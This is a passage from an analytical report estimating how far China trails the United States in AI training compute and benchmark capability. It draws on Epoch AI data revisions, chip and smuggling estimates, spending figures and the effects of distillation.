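4. Add the models released since the old copy. The remaining change comes from new runs.

DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, has a copy of Epoch AI's files from 19 March 2026 that can serve as the old version. Its main file gives the date each record was last modified but not which value changed, so finding the changes still requires comparing two copies.

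Some revisions are visible without the full files. The table compares Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with its capability table from December 2025.

| Model | Mid-2025 list (FLOP) | December 2025 table (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | 3.5e26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0e25 | none |
| GPT-4o | 3.8e25 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | 2.7e25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 | 3.3e25 |
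| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 2.1e25 |

All the changes lower or remove an American figure. They tend to make China look closer, though they don't reflect any new training by Chinese companies. Dropping speculative figures is reasonable in itself, but it means the American trend is estimated from fewer models.

The revision to Grok-3 shows how two changes can hide each other. In mid-2025, Grok-3 had 12.8 times as much compute as GLM-4-Plus, the largest Chinese run on the list, which converts to a lag of 19.0 months. In December the largest American run was Grok 4, with 13.9 times as much as GLM-4-Plus, or 19.6 months. The lag seems to have hardly moved. In fact, the revision to Grok-3 took off two months, and the release of Grok 4 added 2.7. (These figures ignore the time between each release and the date of measurement.)

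Revising one model's compute estimate matters much less when the lag is measured from a trend across several models. Lowering the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.6e25 to 2.7e25 FLOP changes a lag measured from that model alone by about two months, but changes a lag measured from the average of ten models by only 0.2 months.

Added records had a larger effect on the 1e25 threshold. On a page archived in October 2024, Epoch AI described only "a few" models as likely to be above it, and named GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The mid-2025 list has compute figures for 17 models released by then, including the Chinese models GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus. Some of the difference may be loose wording, but Epoch AI also later added estimates based on benchmark scores. If the two Chinese models were among the later additions, an analyst in October 2024 would have found that China hadn't yet crossed the threshold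 and was at least 19 months behind, whereas the same threshold now gives a lag of 10 months.

The archived page also used a growth rate of four times a year for the largest runs, but Epoch AI now uses five times a year. That change alone shortens the lag for a tenfold gap from 20 months to 17.

A recent dispute over DeepSeek shouldn't lead to a revision. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, and claimed that this had let DeepSeek understate its $5.6 million training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Even if they are true, they don't affect the estimate of V3's training compute, which doesn't depend on the cost.

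### Against the 24-month extrapolation

The January 2025 trends imply a lag of about 22 months in July 2026 and 24 months at the end of the year. The model-by-model comparison at 1e25 FLOP gives 28 months in July, when Moonshot announced K3. By 5 December, no further Chinese model was known to be above that threshold, and the lag had reached 33 months. The lag has probably grown somewhat faster than the trends implied. However, the difference in July is within the original estimate's error of about seven months, and one or two unrecorded Chinese runs could account for much of the remaining difference.

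The lag is far longer when measured from the first American model trained with as much compute. By December 2026 it was 36 months if GLM-4-Plus's figure is right, and almost 45 months if K3 is the largest Chinese run.

These longer figures don't refute the extrapolation, because they measure the lag differently. GPT-4 was far ahead of nearly every other model in early 2023, and American companies didn't have six models above 1e25 FLOP until a year later. Epoch AI's trend lines follow the top ten models on each side, so they depend much less on when one company made an unusually large run. A single 1e26 FLOP run by ByteDance would close the open lag at that threshold but move the Chinese trend line only a little.

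The missing American records are a bigger problem for the estimate. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its capability tables up to spring 2026 give compute figures that high for only two, Grok-3 and Grok 4. If most of the others exist but have no figure, the compute gap is larger than the records show, although this wouldn't change the backward lag yet.

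## Checking the compute lag against chips, spending and capability

Evidence on chips and data centres mostly supports the model database's estimate that China is about two years behind the United States in computing power. In test results, Chinese models are only about four to nine months behind. Developers everywhere get more out of each computing operation than they did two years ago, which probably explains more than half of the difference between the two lags without any special Chinese advantage. Distillation from American models may explain a good part of the rest.

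### Chips in each country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to show that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also maintains the model database, but customs records don't depend on parameter or token counts, so they are a fairly independent check.

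Counting chips by owner gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had been falling. The count left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its ownership data in April 2026. They make up roughly 3% of the world total, so including them raises the Chinese share to about 8%, reasonably close to the customs figure.

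China's own chips have added little to its computing power so far. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while roughly one million Nvidia chips reached China legally. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

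### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

The estimate combines two approaches. The first adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the total to account for undetected cases. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by their typical sales, which gives 700,000.

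The weakest input is the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that the known cases cover. Epoch AI assumes it is about 25% but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the alleged total. The Megaspeed allegation is based on the gap between the 136,000 chips it imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. If the missing chips never went to China, the alleged total falls by about 40%.

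An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is well inside Epoch AI's range. Both estimates draw on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Trade data are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

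Including the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's stock by about half, which shortens its lag in chips by roughly six months. The low estimate shortens it by three months and the high one by 11.

The smuggling estimate doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that is generally legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency was mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3. Customs data also miss the rented chips, because they never enter China. The 10% share therefore understates the computing power Chinese developers can use, though no public figure shows by how much.

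### Converting a chip ratio into months

The customs shares imply that the United States has 7.2 times as much AI computing power as China. It would be wrong to convert this ratio using the fivefold annual growth of training runs, because chip stocks grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the lag is

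12 × ln(7.2) / ln(2.5) = 26 months

Using fivefold growth would give a lag of only 15 months. The total stock of chips has grown a little faster than quarterly sales because of a surge in 2023, so the lag in chips is probably 23 or 24 months rather than 26.

Training runs have grown faster than chip stocks partly because companies have built larger clusters. The size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Longer runs and 8-bit arithmetic can also increase the compute used in a training run. The growth rates also cover different periods. The fivefold rate for training runs is an average since 2020, while chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown more slowly since, as Epoch AI notes.

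Training runs can grow faster than the chip stock for some time because even the largest use a tiny part of it. At 40% utilisation, Grok 4 would have needed about 150,000 H100s for 100 days. The world had over 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If runs keep growing fivefold a year and the chip stock 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the stock will double every year, so the difference in growth rates can't last much beyond the early 2030s.

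Leading developers have also gained computing power faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. This growth rate is better than the global one for comparisons between developers, such as the December 2026 projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. That projection puts the gap in compute access between the top five developers on each side at 10 to 1.

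| Quantity | American lead | Growth a year | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips since 2022 | 7.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 26 |
| Compute available to the top five developers | 10-fold | 4-fold | 20 |
| Large data centres (Colossus 2 and Horinger) | 14-fold | 3.3-fold | 27 |
| Largest training runs, extrapolated to the end of 2026 | 23-fold | 4.8-fold | 24 |

The ratios differ by a factor of three, but the lags are all between 20 and 27 months. This supports the database figure fairly well, especially since the first three rows use no information about individual models. It doesn't rule out the longer estimates of up to 33 months, because each row has an error of several months.

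The 10-to-1 projection also looks plausible beside Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of that is about a third of all the chips in China, excluding any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Parrack (2026) puts the national ratio at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in *America and China*, a Freedom Frequency essay.

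The data-centre lag can also be measured without a growth rate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. The largest American data centre was about that size in August 2024, 27 months before the estimate came out. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, about three years after an American site passed that size. Both lags would be shorter if China has a larger site.

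Chinese companies could train much larger models than they are known to have trained. At 30% utilisation, the Horinger site could complete a run of about 2e26 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the high estimate for Kimi K3. The number of chips one company can spare for one model seems to limit training more than the size of the biggest site does.

### Spending on training runs

Spending gives a similar ratio to chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It also estimates that export controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much computing power. The spending gap between individual companies can be larger than fourfold. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and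 China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

A gap in total spending doesn't have to produce an equal gap in training runs, because companies put different shares of their research compute into final runs. Denain and Wu compare OpenAI's share with those of MiniMax and Z.ai, which they estimated partly from the two companies' listing documents.

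| Company | Research compute ($ million) | Share for final training runs | Cost of final runs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 |
| MiniMax | 141 | 22.6% | 32 |
| Z.ai | 216 | 12.3% | 27 |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only 15 times as much on final runs. At fivefold annual growth, the difference between those ratios equals about six months of lag. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on research compute and 18 times as much on final runs, a difference of only two months.

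A company that is catching up might need fewer experiments, since it can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's figures fit this idea, but Z.ai's don't. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models. Excluding those models lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes video research. The periods also differ, since OpenAI's figures are for 2024 and the Chinese companies' figures run into 2025.

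These are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments usually use chips less efficiently, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Each total also covers all the models a company released in a year, so it doesn't measure the size of the largest run.

### How far behind Chinese models are in test results

The best record of the capability lag uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds how long ago the best American score was last at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

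That series ends in December 2025, but the same method works on newer scores from Epoch AI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026. American models first clearly passed that level with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months.

Other figures from 2026 are mostly similar. DeepSeek put V4's lag at three to six months, and scaling01 put Kimi K3's at 4.4 to 6.1 months. Epoch AI found that since January the best downloadable models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months. This only roughly compares China with the United States, though nearly all leading Chinese models have been downloadable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

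Estimates from November are higher. Wang gives six to nine months in the Freedom Frequency essay. The blog post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a lead that has grown from 3–6 months to nine months. The lag may really have grown since the spring, but these estimates are looser judgements than the index scores.

### How much there is to explain

A compute lag of 24 months is consistent with a capability lag of seven, because the two should differ even if Chinese developers have no advantage. The backward compute lag compares a new Chinese model with an American model trained two years earlier on the same number of operations. The new model will be better because methods have improved in the meantime.

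Suppose better methods triple what developers get from each operation every year, and both countries use the same methods at any given time. Then the capability lag should be

months = 12 × ln(compute gap) / ln(growth in compute × growth in efficiency)

With a 23-fold compute gap and 4.8-fold compute growth, this gives a lag of 14 months. Shared progress in methods therefore accounts for 10 of the 17 months between the compute lag and the capability lag. For the lag to be seven months rather than 14, Chinese developers would need to get about five times as much capability from each operation as American ones, or about six times as much if efficiency only doubles each year.

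Part of that fivefold advantage may come from comparing the wrong models, since the American models with the most compute weren't the best ones. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index in January 2026, slightly above Grok 4's 147.4, with about one eighty-sixth of its training compute. But that comparison exaggerates Chinese efficiency, because GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 with an estimated eighth of Grok 4's compute. If the best American models have ten times as much compute as the best Chinese ones, rather than 23 times, the expected capability lag falls to 10 months and the advantage left to explain is only about twofold.

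It is impossible to say which ratio is right because the compute figures for American models of 2026 are missing. The unexplained advantage is probably between twofold and fivefold, but it could be larger if the newest American models were trained with far more compute than Grok 4.

### Better algorithms and copied methods

Chinese developers have good reason to look for efficient methods, and they have found some. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with a more efficient form of attention and a widely used method of reinforcement learning. A company with few chips may also take risks that a larger rival avoids, because it loses less if a training run fails.

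Chinese developers seem unlikely to hold a lasting twofold to fivefold advantage from better algorithms alone. Testing new methods takes compute, and American companies have far more of it. They also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer design behind modern language models, the scaling laws that guide large training runs, and reasoning models. Chinese developers publish much of their work, so any lead they gain in methods is hard to keep.

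Leading and trailing developers also copy each other, but copying matters more for the one that is behind. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less training compute.

Copying helps to explain why both countries share the same progress in methods, so it accounts for much of the 10 months above. It can't explain the remaining seven months, because a developer that copies perfectly only catches up with the leader. In practice, the copier ends up slightly behind, since it has to work out what the leader did and then do a new training run, which takes perhaps three months. MiniMax and Z.ai also still use most of their research compute for something other than final training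 runs, which suggests that copying hasn't removed their need to experiment.

### Distillation from American models

Distillation can give a follower more capability per operation, because the leader paid for the teacher model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the students reached scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, that would normally have taken several times as much pre-training compute. Their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, would normally have taken at least a hundred times as much.

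Distillation passes on narrow skills more easily than broad knowledge, particularly to small models. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 84% on MATH, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on GPQA, compared with R1's 72%. Olmo 3, an American open model, may be a better guide to general performance. It beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its developers' method.

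Getting enough data for distillation doesn't seem to be an obstacle. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that these might have yielded 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Epoch AI also guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. This reduction is about the size of the unexplained advantage, which makes distillation the strongest single candidate to explain it. The estimate rests on patchy evidence, though, and companies still have to run their own reinforcement learning to build models that reason well across many tasks.

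The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic also wants the government to disrupt distillation, but it competes with the companies it accuses. Neither the committee nor Anthropic estimates how many months of progress China gains from distillation.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the US government and American developers are clamping down on Chinese access to chips and to model outputs at the same time, so it will be hard to tell which restriction caused any change in the capability lag in 2027. If American companies cut off distillation alone, and the capability lag grew while the compute lag stayed on trend, the loss of distillation would be the likely reason.

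### Serving users and running experiments

American companies use much of their compute for purposes other than training their next model. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, according to Epoch AI, and about a tenth of its research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. This is a good reason not to expect the national chip ratio to match the ratio of compute used in training runs.

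Spending on serving users and on experiments is a poor explanation for the short capability lag. The database counts only the operations used for training, so it already excludes what OpenAI spends on serving users. Experiments should also make American models better for their size, which would lengthen the capability lag.

Chinese companies may devote an even larger share of their chips to serving customers. Alibaba's Lin Junyang made his remark about a 10- to 100-fold compute gap at a Beijing panel on 10 January 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he adds that American labs put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while meeting delivery requirements takes up the vast majority of his own team's compute. If that is typical, the gap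 in research compute is wider than the gap in chips. Lin was describing American labs from outside and gave no figures for either side, so his remark is better evidence about Alibaba than about OpenAI.

### Undercounted Chinese compute

Chinese developers might have trained with more compute than the records show. Smuggled chips and compute rented abroad make this sound plausible, and ByteDance or Alibaba could have completed large training runs without publishing the details.

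Unreported compute doesn't explain a fivefold advantage for the best-documented models. V4-Pro's true training compute would have to be nearly 5e25 FLOP, which at 49 billion active parameters means training on 160 trillion tokens instead of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek reports. Hidden post-training or synthetic data could account for some extra compute, but American figures leave out the same things. More American records are also missing, so correcting both sides would probably widen the compute gap.

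### Whether compute matters less than people thought

Some people conclude from the short capability lag that compute isn't very important and chip controls are therefore a weak tool. The argument has some force, because if a developer can stay within six months of the frontier with a tenth of the compute, denying it chips has not kept it from building strong models.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) replies that export controls have less effect on individual training runs than on a whole AI ecosystem. A country can nearly always gather enough chips to train one good model. Serving that model to hundreds of millions of people while running thousands of experiments for the next one is harder. Lin's complaint about delivery fits this reply well.

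Measuring the lag in months can also make a large compute gap look small. When compute and methods improve as quickly as in the example above, a tenfold compute gap corresponds to only 10 months of capability progress. Compute could therefore be very important even if the lag is short, provided that methods spread quickly. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, which would be surprising if better methods could fully replace compute.

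The AI Futures Project used a different argument to forecast a lag of three to six months through 2028, despite a fivefold American lead in chips. It expected American chips to stay divided among competing companies, while China pooled two thirds of its own in one national project. The leading American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's, a gap equal to three to five months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. China hasn't visibly pooled its chips, so the forecast could give the right lag for 2026 for the wrong reason.

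Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI systems take over more of the research, since a country with nine times the compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments. If so, the capability lag could grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.
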